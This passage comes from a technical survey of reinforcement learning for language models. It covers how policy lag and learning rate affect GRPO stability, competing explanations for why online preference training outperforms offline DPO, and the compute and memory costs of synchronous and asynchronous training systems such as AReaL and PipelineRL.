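The learning rate also affects how much lag is safe. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained two small Llama models with ordinary GRPO and varied both the refresh interval and the learning rate. The table shows when the reward collapsed, with the same results for the one-billion-parameter and three-billion-parameter models:

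| Refresh interval | Learning rate $10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 updates | Update 32 | Update 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 updates | Update 32 | Update 64 | Update 160 | Stable |
| 32 updates | Update 32 | Update 64 | Update 160 | Update 320 |

Doubling the interval roughly halved the highest safe learning rate, so the product of the interval and the learning rate is a better guide to stability than lag alone. Runs were stable when this product was at most $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ and collapsed when it was $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or more. Among the runs that collapsed, a lower learning rate only delayed the failure. Some of these runs improved at first, so a short test can make an unstable setting look safe.

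Losses designed for old answers seem to tolerate much more. Meta's semi-online DPO on mathematics had a product of $10^{-4}$ at $s = 100$, about 30 times the level at which these GRPO runs collapsed, and OAPL's 50-update runs had $5 \times 10^{-5}$. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* uses a modified GRPO that refreshes the generator even less often, only four times in 4,096 updates. Standard GRPO, with 1,024 refreshes over the same number of updates, had higher average accuracy on only one of five models.

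That result depended on changing the loss. With a refresh only every 1,024 updates, GRPO leveled off early with its usual clipping range, and learned quickly but then collapsed with a much wider one. The modified version keeps the wide range but ignores any below-average answer containing a token that has become almost impossible under the current policy. In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), GRPO and two variants were also highly unstable at large lags on models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, while a loss designed for such lags was not.

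Mistakes in the experimental setup can easily distort these comparisons, as Pan found in his own work (*Probe the Harness*, 2026). When he first compared a new method with a standard importance-ratio correction at long refresh intervals, the new method appeared to perform better. He then found four faults in his setup, including that one of his two training programs had used the same batch of answers for its first 33 updates. After he fixed the faults, the two methods performed equally well in one program, and the new method kept a smaller lead in the other.

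Pan's corrected results also show that a threshold from one setup does little to predict the threshold in another. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics for 100 updates. With a refresh every 96 updates, nearly all the answers came from the starting model, yet GRPO with the correction finished at 76% to 79% accuracy. Without it, accuracy fell to between 10% and 28%. But with a refresh every 64 updates, uncorrected GRPO finished at 74% to 78%. The product of interval and learning rate in those runs was 40 times the level at which the Llama models collapsed.

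## Competing explanations for the advantage of fresh samples

Tests of policy lag measure how old an answer can be before learning suffers, but they don't explain why fresh answers help. Their advantage is surprising when the reward comes from a model of human preferences, because DPO and online methods can start from the same data, a set of comparisons in which people chose between two answers. DPO fits the policy to these comparisons directly. Online methods first fit a reward model to them, then use it to score new answers from the policy. No person looks at the new answers, so their scores contain no information about human preferences beyond what was already in the comparisons and the pretrained model, and DPO has access to both.

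The same conclusion follows from the data processing inequality, a general result in information theory that no calculation on a dataset can add to the information it contains about its source. Training a reward model can lose information about people's preferences but can't create any. In principle, sampling isn't necessary, because with unlimited computing power one could calculate the best policy for a reward model from the closed-form formula.

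### Why the two approaches should agree

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) states this puzzle as a theorem. Any policy implies a reward model that scores each answer by the logarithm of its probability under that policy. The theorem assumes that the separate reward model can represent exactly the same scoring functions as the policies, and that the optimizer always finds the best solution. Its simplest form also leaves out the reference policy, so the online method maximizes expected reward plus entropy, $H(\pi)$, which measures how varied the policy's answers are.

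Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that best fits the comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. Fitting the reward model maximizes the same likelihood over the same set of functions, so it gives $\hat r(x,y) = \log \hat\pi(y \mid x)$. The online stage then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] + H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \hat\pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi)$$

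This reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \hat\pi$, so online training ends at the policy that the direct fit had already found.

A second theorem adds the reference policy and shows that DPO and online training with a KL penalty also have the same optima. It further assumes that the policies the model can represent include the best fits among all possible policies, both with and without the reference policy in the loss. Neither theorem depends on the number of comparisons or on which answers the comparisons cover.

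Real datasets leave out most possible answers, so many policies may fit the comparisons equally well. A revised version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* extends the proofs to this case and shows that offline and online training have the same set of best policies. But the proofs don't determine which of these policies a real optimizer will reach, or how close it will get with limited data. If online training does better in practice, the reason must be something the assumptions rule out.

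### Google DeepMind's controlled comparison

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, had already tested several possible reasons at Google DeepMind. They used the same loss, IPO, for both approaches. IPO resembles DPO but sets a target for each pair of answers. With $h$ again standing for an answer's log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy, the loss is

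$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta\,(h(x,y_c) - h(x,y_r)) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2\Big]$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the chosen answer's log-ratio exceeds the rejected answer's by 5. The odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one are then about 148 times what they were under the reference policy. These figures follow the paper's appendix; the version of the loss in its main text appears to have $\beta$ inverted.

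To avoid collecting new human ratings, the researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on the human comparisons and treated its choices as correct. They relabeled the original pairs with this model and used those labels for the offline runs. For the online runs, they trained a 770-million-parameter preference model on the same labels and used it to label fresh pairs from the policy, which also had 770 million parameters. If anything, offline training had better labels, since they came directly from the golden model.

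The researchers also used the golden model to judge the finished policies against a fixed opponent. They plotted each checkpoint's win rate against its KL divergence from the starting policy, so that a method couldn't look better just because it had moved further from that policy. They did this for summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chat Arena, a set of conversations in which people compared chatbots.

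On all four tasks, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy drifted from its starting point, the usual pattern of over-optimization. At a given KL divergence, the online runs generally won more often. Their peaks were also higher, even though the researchers tried many settings offline and only one online. The difference was larger on summarization and helpfulness than on the other two tasks. Comparing runs at equal KL divergence doesn't account for compute, though, and the online runs needed more.

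### The same data in a different order

An online run trains on answers from many versions of the policy, so its advantage may come from more varied data. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all the data from an online run, including the labels, and trained a new policy on it offline. In the original order, this reproduces the online run almost exactly, because the same starting weights receive the same batches. When they shuffled the data, it gave little improvement over ordinary offline training on most tasks, even though it contained the same answers and labels as the online run.

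Shuffling breaks the match between each answer and the policy that learns from it. A policy near the start of training may receive answers from a much later version, and one near the end may receive early answers that it would no longer write. But the match doesn't have to be exact. Slight shuffling did little harm, and performance dropped only when the data were more thoroughly mixed. Meta's semi-online results fit this pattern, since DPO worked about as well with moderately old answers as with fresh ones.

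On Chat Arena, however, the shuffled data came much closer to online performance, so variety may explain more of the advantage there. Variety also explained more when the researchers replaced IPO with supervised training on the better answer of each pair, because shuffled online data then did about as well as the online run. Ordinary offline training with this loss still did worse than online training on two of the three tasks they tested, so the online advantage isn't limited to losses that compare two answers.

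Larger policies gave a similar result. The researchers trained models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. As size increased, training on shuffled data came considerably closer to online training on two of three tasks, while ordinary offline training caught up more slowly. For today's much larger models, the order of the data may therefore matter less and its variety more. But even if variety explained the whole advantage of online training, engineers would still have to run the online method first to get this dataset.

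Offline training on better answers improved the starting policy only slightly in an experiment by Tang and colleagues. They generated both answers in every pair with the final online policy, which had a high win rate, and had the golden model label the pairs. This result is compatible with DeepSeek's success in distilling R1, because supervised fine-tuning makes good answers more probable, while IPO only changes the odds between two answers. A policy that would rarely generate either answer may improve little from training on which is better.

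The researchers then varied where the pairs came from. Pairing an answer from the starting policy with one from a partly trained policy worked much better than pairing answers from two later policies, even when those two policies differed greatly in quality. This counts against the theory behind the Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 datasets that a large difference in quality matters more than where the answers come from. The tests used small models and different tasks, so they don't show that those developers made a mistake.

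Perhaps a separate preference model is better at telling good answers from bad. A policy trained with DPO or IPO can also be used as a classifier, by picking the answer with the higher log-ratio. On their training data, the separate models were right about 70% to 90% of the time, while offline policies peaked at around 70%. But offline policies that classified better did not tend to write better answers. The online policies classified the original pairs correctly less than half the time and still wrote better answers than the offline policies.

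The probability of the winning answers in the dataset fell in every run, and it fell most in offline training. A pairwise loss allows this as long as the probability of the rejected answers falls further. Online training uses only answers that the policy is likely to write, so the loss acts more directly on what it will write next. This mechanism is plausible, but Tang and colleagues reached it mainly by ruling out other explanations.

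### Answers missing from the dataset

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) offer a more precise explanation in *The Importance of Online Data*. They argue that an offline loss can't properly keep the policy near the reference policy. The KL divergence in the original objective is an average over the trained policy's own answers, but an offline loss constrains the policy only on answers in the dataset, so probability can move to other answers without penalty.

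Even a small error can cause this. Suppose that there are three possible answers, the reference policy never gives the third, and DPO's implied rewards for the first two are both 0.01 too low. At $\beta = 0.1$, each of these two answers then has only $e^{-0.1} = 0.905$ times its optimal probability, and the missing 9.5% goes to the third answer. The KL divergence becomes infinite, but the DPO loss doesn't change, because both log-ratios are off by the same amount.

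*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which DPO can end up putting 90% probability on an answer that the reference policy never gives, while PPO puts all the probability on the best of the other answers. Song and colleagues object that this example requires people to agree perfectly on every comparison, which would imply an unlimited difference in reward. Their own example works with limited rewards and very small errors.

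The general result bounds the loss in performance using coverage, which is how well the reference policy's answers represent those of other policies. Let $C$ be the largest value of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for any answer. If the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's answers is at most $\epsilon$, the loss is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\epsilon}$. For DPO, $C$ is the maximum over all possible policies, but for online training it is the maximum only over policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

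Online training gets this advantage because its reward model gives limited scores. If they lie between $-R$ and $R$, moving away from the reference policy can't raise the expected reward by more than $2R$. The optimal policy would never accept a KL penalty larger than that gain, so

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}$$

DPO's implied reward has no such limit, because the policy can make the log-ratio arbitrarily large. This difference is also why the result doesn't contradict the equivalence theorem, which assumes that both approaches can represent the same rewards. Without the limit, online training would also fail on Song and colleagues' example.

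Real language models give every text some probability, so the KL divergence isn't infinite. But a long answer can have such a tiny probability that the guarantee for DPO is useless in practice. Song and colleagues point out that $C$ can be very large for online training too. Online training has the better guarantee in their theorem, but it may not do much better on a given task.

They also tested the idea with HyPO, which trains on the usual fixed pairs with the DPO loss but keeps sampling from the policy to estimate and penalize its KL divergence from the reference model. Nothing scores the new samples, so any benefit has to come from keeping the policy closer to the reference model. On summaries of online forum posts, HyPO raised the win rate over DPO from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. KL divergence fell from 45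 to 27 and from 69 to 49, respectively.

HyPO also did better than DPO with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scoring 30.7 against 28.4 on length-corrected AlpacaEval. On MT-Bench, another chat test, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. Fresh samples can evidently help even without scores. But HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO on the summaries, so poor restraint seems to explain only part of the difference.

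Moving probability to unseen answers can also be useful. In an example from the same paper, a model represents three answers by two features, and the second answer lies halfway between the other two. All three start with a probability of one third. If training on a preference for the second answer over the first shifts the model's weights toward the second feature, the probabilities might become 9%, 24% and 67%, because the third answer has the most of that feature. Both answers in the dataset, including the preferred one, become less probable. This outcome is right only if the third answer is the best, and is otherwise a serious mistake.

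### A reward model from the same comparisons

Tang and colleagues' preference model took both answers as input together, whereas a policy computes each answer's probability separately. The preference model could therefore represent preferences that the policy could not. Swamy and colleagues matched the theorem's assumptions more closely. They used the forum summaries and Pythia, a family of small open models. Their reward model started from the same supervised checkpoint as the policy, was trained on the same comparisons, and had only one extra layer. Both approaches used the DPO loss with the same settings.

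In what they call online DPO, however, the starting policy writes all the summaries, 25 for every prompt, before the first update. The reward model ranks them, and DPO trains on the best and worst. By the usual definition, this is offline training on the model's own answers, or two-stage training if the starting policy has already been through DPO. The experiments therefore test the value of a separate reward model and of training on the policy's own answers, but not the value of sampling throughout training.

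GPT-4o compared the results with human-written summaries for 600 posts. The win rates, in percent, are averages over three training runs:

| Training after SFT | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO on the human comparisons, one pass | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO on the human comparisons, two passes | 52.2 | Not reported |
| DPO on the SFT model's own summaries | 56.1 | 60.8 |
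| One pass on the human comparisons, then DPO on that model's own summaries | 59.3 | 59.4 |

More training doesn't explain the difference, because the second and fourth rows have the same number of updates, as do the third and fifth. GPT-4o's preferences as a judge don't seem to be the cause either, because the trained model's own summaries also improved the training objective, which involves no outside judge. With the smaller model, these summaries added almost ten points to a policy that had already trained on all the human comparisons.

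The test of narrower data is harder to interpret. It used pairs of the SFT model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Ordinary DPO on these pairs reached 56.8%, close to the 58.8% from training on the SFT model's summaries with reward-model labels. A second stage, on new summaries from the DPO policy, reached 65.2%. Swamy and colleagues take this as evidence that the advantage of reward models doesn't come from more varied data. The results also fit Tang and colleagues' view, since the gap between ordinary DPO and training with reward-model labels nearly disappeared once the original pairs came from the SFT model, and new summaries from the DPO policy then added more than eight points. But GPT-4o supplied both the labels and the final judgments, so this isn't a clean test of freshness.

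Another possible explanation is that offline training has a harder optimization problem. Swamy and colleagues attribute this view to Xu and colleagues, who compared offline DPO with online PPO. Swamy and colleagues reply that their own experiments all use the same loss, so only the data can explain the difference. But the same loss can be easier to minimize on some data than on others, so their reply doesn't rule out this explanation.

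They therefore tested a more specific idea, that extra samples might make the search easier even if they add no information. Extra digits do this in a sudoku that already has only one solution. They nearly tripled the number of prompts for which the policy wrote summaries, but the win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. More samples of this kind therefore helped little, although new answers from a changing policy might still help.

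*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) emphasizes whether the best answers under the learned reward resemble those in the dataset. If they don't, online training can move toward them and sample there. If the dataset already contains them, fresh sampling may offer no clear gain. Tajwar and colleagues group on-policy sampling with losses that lower the probability of bad answers, because both are mode-seeking, meaning that they concentrate probability on some high-reward answers instead of spreading it over everything in the data. DPO also lowers the probability of bad answers, so on this view it already has part of the advantage of fresh sampling.

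This explanation requires the reward model to be reliable on answers unlike its training data. Over-optimization shows that it often isn't, but it may still be more reliable than the policy. Swamy and colleagues compared their separate reward model with the rewards implied by two policies, one trained with DPO and one with the same loss but no reference policy. The separate model predicted preferences best on new comparisons from the original source. At the smaller size, its likelihood was 0.593, compared with 0.567 without a reference policy, 0.526 for DPO and 0.5 for random guessing.

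The likelihoods depend partly on how confident each model is, and the separate reward model also trained with a learning rate ten times as high. In a second test, each model picked the best of up to 25 generated summaries. This choice depends only on how the model ranks the summaries, not on its confidence, and the separate reward model still did best when the sets were large enough. The 2026 work on preference distillation had a similar result. These findings are consistent with Tajwar and colleagues' explanation, but they do not explain why two models with the same starting weights and data should differ.

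### Checking may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues' own explanation is that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one, a difference they call a generation–verification gap. Someone who sees a few routes through a maze can soon learn that a good one reaches the exit without crossing a wall. Walking the maze without searching requires knowing which way to turn at every junction.

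A policy faces the second kind of problem. A reward model can wait for the whole answer, but a policy has to choose each token before it has written the rest. With $\beta = 1$ and no reference policy, the ideal probability of the next token $a$ after the text so far, $h$, is

$$\pi^*(a \mid h) \propto \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } h,\,a} \exp\big(r(x,y)\big)$$

The sum covers every way of continuing the answer. Fitting a policy directly to preferences therefore means learning something like the Q-values in ILQL, which already account for what comes later. In theory the reward function and the policy determine each other, but deriving the policy from the reward requires solving a reinforcement-learning problem.

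Neural networks also tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they are large enough to represent both. If the true reward is simple, a reward model can approximate it well from limited comparisons. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO searches all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two-stage method finds the best fit to the comparisons within this smaller set, provided the model can represent the policies in it.

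Their evidence that summaries are easier to judge than to write comes from changing the size of the reward model. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. They then tried two tasks on which the advantage ought to disappear.

In one experiment, the model wrote two-word summaries, a task that requires hardly any planning ahead. DPO had a win rate of 21.9%, and further training on the model's own summaries raised it to only 23.2%. In the other, the score measured how much of a hidden human-written summary the model's summary reproduced in the same order. To check a summary properly by this measure, a model would have to know the hidden text, and then it could simply copy it. DPO scored 0.354, further training on the model's own summaries gave 0.352, and a second pass of ordinary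 DPO gave 0.358.

Both results match the prediction, but other explanations predict them too. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a dataset can cover them better, in which case Song and colleagues' theory also predicts a smaller difference. With the hidden summaries, the reward model had to infer text that wasn't in its input, so it may just have been too inaccurate to help.

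The hypothesis also implies that the advantage should vanish with unlimited preference data, because the comparisons would then fully determine the best policy. When Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of their data, the advantage stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points. They suggest that even the full dataset is far too small to eliminate it. They may be right, but that would make the prediction hard to test. A clear advantage that persisted with vastly more data would count against the hypothesis, as would one on tasks where checking is as hard as writing. They also predict a larger advantage on tasks that need long planning, so failing to find one would be further evidence against the hypothesis.

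Their explanation is also hard to reconcile with the shuffling experiment. Tang and colleagues' online and shuffled runs learned from the same answers, labeled by the same separate preference model, but the online run did better on most tasks. In Meta's experiments on open-ended requests, offline and online DPO also used the same reward model, and online DPO did much better. A model that judges answers may be easier to learn from limited data, but a policy seems to need answers close to its own to make full use of those judgments. If so, the two groups have explained different parts of the advantage.

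### When a verifier scores the answers

A verifier removes much of the original puzzle, because checking each new answer provides new information. Each right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit, but online training keeps collecting marks, while an offline method gets them only for the answers in its dataset. Swamy and colleagues note that their argument would still apply to a reward model learned from right-or-wrong labels. The argument doesn't extend to a program that keeps checking new answers.

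Coverage matters more in this setting because no loss can make up for correct solutions missing from the dataset. Tajwar and colleagues' point about high-reward answers outside the data is also stronger here, since a good verifier remains accurate on unfamiliar answers, while a reward model may not.

Moving away from the reference policy probably matters less, because an unusual solution can still be correct. But when a verifier checks only the final result, the rest of the output can drift, which may be why R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning.

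The generation–verification gap still helps explain why this kind of training is possible, because comparing a result with a known answer is much easier than solving the problem. However, the argument about limited data no longer applies in the same way, because the checker does not have to be learned from examples.

The benefit of matching answers to the current policy should hold regardless of where the labels come from, because it concerns how a policy learns from labeled answers. How close the match must be depends on the loss, since OAPL works with much older answers than ordinary GRPO does.

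## Compute and memory costs

Generation is usually the slowest part of online training, so training time depends partly on how recent the answers need to be. Engineers can shorten training by reusing old answers or by keeping the hardware busier while the policy generates new ones.

### One online step

To compare the stages of training, it helps to count operations, meaning single multiplications or additions. When a language model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the model does about 2 operations per parameter. Training takes about 6, because the software must also work out how each weight should change. These figures leave out attention, which adds more work for long answers. A GRPO step then looks like this:

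| Stage | What happens | Operations per parameter per token |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | The policy writes answers one token at a time | 2 |
| Scoring | A verifier checks each result, or a reward model reads each answer | Almost none for a simple verifier; 2 for a reward model |
| Old and reference probabilities | Each model reads the finished answers once | 2 for each model |
| Gradient update | The policy reads the answers again and the optimizer changes its weights | 6 |
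| Weight transfer | The generator receives the new weights | None |

Some systems record the old policy's probabilities during generation, which avoids one of these forward passes. With both passes and a verifier, the step takes about 12 operations per parameter per token, only 2 of which are for generation.

Generation takes most of the time in a training step. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes it as by far the slowest stage, and *DORA* puts its usual share at 50% to 80% of a step. In *DORA*'s tests with a 32-billion-parameter model, generation took 65% of each synchronous step on 64 GPUs and 73% on 128.

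*Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) reconstructs the GPU time for a step with 2,048 rollouts from separate measurements on one GPU. In its two cases, generation took 1.60 and 2.46 GPU-hours, the updates took 0.57 and 1.24, and computing the old policy's probabilities took 0.14 and 0.32. Generation therefore took 69% of the total in the first case and 61% in the second. These totals exclude scoring, weight transfer and communication between GPUs.

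Weight transfer can take minutes. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system with one machine for training and three for generation. The system took 182 seconds to save new weights, convert them for the generation software and load them, compared with 763 seconds to generate a batch and 288 seconds to train on one. But generation continued while the weights were saved and converted, and paused only for the 74-second load, so the generation machines were busy about 91% of the time.

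When answers are short, training can take longer than generation. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to write summaries, using one GPU for generation and three for training. Training took twice as long as generation on three times as many GPUs, so it used about six times as much GPU time.

### Why generation is slow

A model generates an answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the GPU reads all the weights from its memory. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model take up 16 GB. An Nvidia H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading the weights once takes about 4.8 milliseconds. The calculations for one token would take about 0.016 milliseconds at full speed. A GPU generating a single answer therefore spends nearly all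 its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. During the gradient update, all the tokens already exist, so the GPU can process thousands of them each time it reads the weights.

Generating many answers at once lets the GPU use each read of the model's weights from memory for all of them. In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) found that the throughput of a seven-billion-parameter model on an H100 rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous answers, up to about 128.

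Long answers limit how many rollouts a GPU can generate at once, because it must store an attention cache for each one. The cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to process them again. For each token, Llama-3.1-8B stores two vectors of 1,024 numbers in each of its 32 layers, which takes 128 KiB. A rollout of about 32,000 tokens therefore needs about 4 GiB, and an 80 GB GPU has room for about 14 such rollouts after loading the weights. The GPU also has to read the weights and every rollout's cache each time it generates a token for each rollout. Near the end of 14 long rollouts, this means reading about 76 GB, which takes 23 milliseconds, compared with 5 milliseconds for the weights alone.

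The longest answers cause a further delay. *DORA* reports that in reasoning tasks the longest 1% of answers can be more than ten times the median length. As the short answers finish, each GPU has fewer answers left to generate, but it still reads all the model's weights for every token. At 4.8 milliseconds per token, a 32,000-token answer takes more than two and a half minutes, even if the GPU is generating nothing else. Adding more GPUs, each with its own copy of the model, doesn't make that answer finish sooner, and in a synchronous system the other GPUs have to wait for it.

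### What offline training saves

Offline training on a model's own answers also requires generation. PCL-Reasoner-V1.5 generated 48,544 long rollouts before training and reused the ones it kept. An online run of the same length that used each rollout only once would have needed more than twice as many. Only training on existing answers, such as the human-written programs in CodeNet, avoids generation altogether.

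Offline training saves the most compute when many experiments share one dataset. Suppose that generating the answers for a run takes 4 units of compute and training on them takes 1. A single run then takes 5 units, whether online or offline. An engineer who tries ten learning rates online generates new answers for each run, which takes $10 \times (4 + 1) = 50$ units in total. Offline, the ten runs share one dataset and take $4 + 10 \times 1 = 14$ units.

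Training in two rounds, as OAPL did for code, would fall between these figures. The ten runs can share the first round's answers but not the second's, so if each round needs half the answers, the total is $2 + 10 \times (2 + 1) = 32$ units. OAPL also used about a third as many answers as DeepCoder.

The offline total of 14 units applies only if every trial can use the same answers. A trial with new prompts or a different starting model may need new data. The comparison also doesn't measure the quality of the resulting models, and in Meta's experiments offline DPO produced worse models than online DPO.

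Even a single offline run can use fewer GPU-hours than an online one, because its generators never wait for an update and can keep their batches large. In the reconstruction in *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, larger batches reduced generation from 1.60 to 0.76 GPU-hours in one case and from 2.46 to 1.76 in the other. Proportional savings would reduce generation in the illustration from 4 units to between 1.9 and 2.9. Online systems can get much of this saving if they start the next batch before every answer in the current one is finished.

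### Memory for an eight-billion-parameter model

Training needs far more memory than generation. In a common setup, each parameter takes 2 bytes for the weight and 2 for its gradient. Adam, the usual optimizer, also keeps a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages computed from past gradients, which take another 12 bytes. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, so an eight-billion-parameter model needs 128 GB. A copy that only generates or scores text needs just the weights, which take 16 GB.

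PPO with a KL penalty uses four models, as *Jet-RL* (2026) explains: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value model. The optimizer updates the value model as well as the policy, so at the same size it needs another 128 GB. The table assumes that every model has eight billion parameters:

| Method | Models in memory besides the policy in training | Total |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, reference probabilities computed in advance | None | 128 GB |
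| DPO | Reference policy | 144 GB |
| GRPO with a verifier and no KL penalty | Generation copy | 144 GB |
| GRPO with a verifier and a KL penalty | Generation copy, reference policy | 160 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model and a KL penalty | Generation copy, reference policy, reward model | 176 GB |
| PPO with a reward model and a KL penalty | Generation copy, reference policy, reward model, value model | 304 GB |

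The totals leave out attention caches, which add about 32 GiB for a group of eight 32,000-token rollouts. They also leave out the intermediate results stored to compute gradients, whose size depends on the number and length of the answers. Even the setup with the smallest total needs at least two 80 GB GPUs, so engineers divide the memory among several.

Offline DPO doesn't need to keep the reference policy in memory during training, because neither the answers nor the reference changes. Engineers can run the reference policy over the dataset once and store one log-probability for each answer. This also saves computation, since repeated passes through the data reuse the stored values. Online methods can't do this, because the reference policy has to compute a log-probability for each new answer, but they can save the same memory by dropping the KL penalty. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026),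 in *R³L*, removed both the penalty and the importance ratio from their GRPO-like method, partly to reduce memory and computation.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the largest item in the table. It freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that modify their effect. If these matrices contain 1% as many parameters as the model, they need about 1.3 GB for weights, gradients and Adam's data. With 16 GB for the frozen weights, the policy takes about 17 GB instead of 128. The frozen model can also serve as the reference policy when the added matrices are switched off, and only those matrices have to be sent to the generator after each update. LoRA reduces the gradient update from about 6 operations per parameter per token to about 4, because the frozen weights need no gradients of their own. But it doesn't shrink the attention cache or speed up generation, and it restricts how training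 can change the weights.

Offloading also saves GPU memory, by moving data to the computer's ordinary memory while the GPU doesn't need it. For a model with 8 billion parameters, Adam's 12 bytes per parameter come to 96 GB, which would take about two seconds to move at 50 GB per second. That is a small delay if the GPU then spends several minutes generating answers. Offloading is less attractive when generation and training alternate every few seconds.

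### How asynchronous systems save time

An asynchronous system does roughly the same calculations as a synchronous one. In the illustration above, generation takes four fifths of the work. If engineers assign 80% of the GPUs to generation and 20% to training, both groups finish a batch at the same time, but they complete batches no faster than if all the GPUs generated each batch and then trained on it. The asynchronous system saves the time that a synchronous one would waste waiting for long answers or running small batches.

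Noukhovitch and colleagues tested a simple version of asynchronous training, in which the generator writes one batch while the trainer learns from the previous one. They trained Llama 3.1 8B as a chat assistant with online DPO on eight H100s. The synchronous run took 230 minutes and the asynchronous run 142, and GPT-4o preferred each model's answers to human-written ones 57.2% of the time. On grade-school mathematics with a one-billion-parameter model, asynchronous training reduced the time from 218 to 129 minutes, with accuracy of 52.6% compared with 52.2% for the synchronous run. The paper describes these gains as 38% and 68% faster, but the first figure is the reduction in time and the second is the increase in speed. Calculated the same way, the asynchronous runs were 1.6 and 1.7 times as fast as the synchronous ones.

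Both comparisons used inefficient synchronous systems. In the chat experiment, the synchronous run reserved one GPU for generation and seven for training, so one group was always idle. In the mathematics experiment, the synchronous run generated answers with a training library, although Noukhovitch and colleagues had found specialized generation software to be 12 times as fast in a separate test. They acknowledge that well-optimized synchronous software would probably have beaten their setup.

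Their system also still waits for the longest answer in each batch. Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL*, designed a system that doesn't. Slides that accompany *AReaL* illustrate the problem with a batch of ten-minute rollouts and a single two-hour one. A GPU that finishes after ten minutes would be idle for 92% of the time. AReaL separates generation from training completely:

1. A controller sends prompts to the generators, which start a new answer whenever they have room.
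2. Each finished answer goes to a scoring service and then into a buffer.
3. As soon as the buffer holds enough answers for a batch, the trainer takes the oldest ones, uses each of them once and updates the policy.
4. The generators pause to load the new weights. They recompute the attention caches of their unfinished answers and then continue writing.
5. The controller stops sending prompts if new answers might exceed the maximum lag.

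The controller enforces that maximum by counting. With a batch size of $B$, a maximum lag of $\eta$ and a policy that has had $i$ updates, it allows answer number $N$ to start only if

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N-1}{B} \right\rfloor \le i + \eta$$

With batches of 512 answers and a maximum lag of 8, the generators can start 4,608 answers before the first update. Each update then allows another 512.

Fu and colleagues assigned three quarters of their GPUs to generation. They compared AReaL with a synchronous version of the same system and with verl, a widely used synchronous program. They trained the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics and the other two on code.

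| Model | GPUs | AReaL, hours | Synchronous AReaL, hours | verl, hours (estimated) | Speed-up over verl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 128 | 14.8 | 41.0 | 33.6 | 2.3 |
| 7B | 192 | 25.4 | 57.7 | 52.1 | 2.1 |
| 14B | 256 | 21.9 | 48.8 | 44.4 | 2.0 |
| 32B | 384 | 31.1 | 51.1 | 46.4 | 1.5 |

The best-known result, a speed-up of 2.77 times, is for the smallest model and is measured against the synchronous version of AReaL, which was slower than verl at every model size. A speed-up of 1.5 to 2.3 times is a fairer summary. The synchronous and asynchronous versions of AReaL produced models with almost the same scores, except at 14B, where the asynchronous model scored 1.4 points higher.

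### What happens to unfinished answers

When new weights arrive, many answers are still incomplete. AReaL finishes them with the new weights. Discarding them would remove mostly long answers and bias the training data toward short ones. Interrupting answers to load new weights raised AReaL's generation throughput by 12% for the 1.5B model and 17% for the 7B model, compared with waiting for the answers to finish.

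PipelineRL also switches to new weights in the middle of an answer, but it keeps the old attention cache, so generation pauses only briefly. The beginning of an answer may come from a much older policy than the end. If the longest answer takes 300 seconds to generate and each update takes 20, that answer's first tokens will be 15 updates old when it is complete.

Piché and colleagues express the tradeoff between speed and freshness as a product:

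$$\frac{\text{reward gained}}{\text{time}} = \frac{\text{reward gained}}{\text{answer}} \times \frac{\text{answers}}{\text{time}}$$

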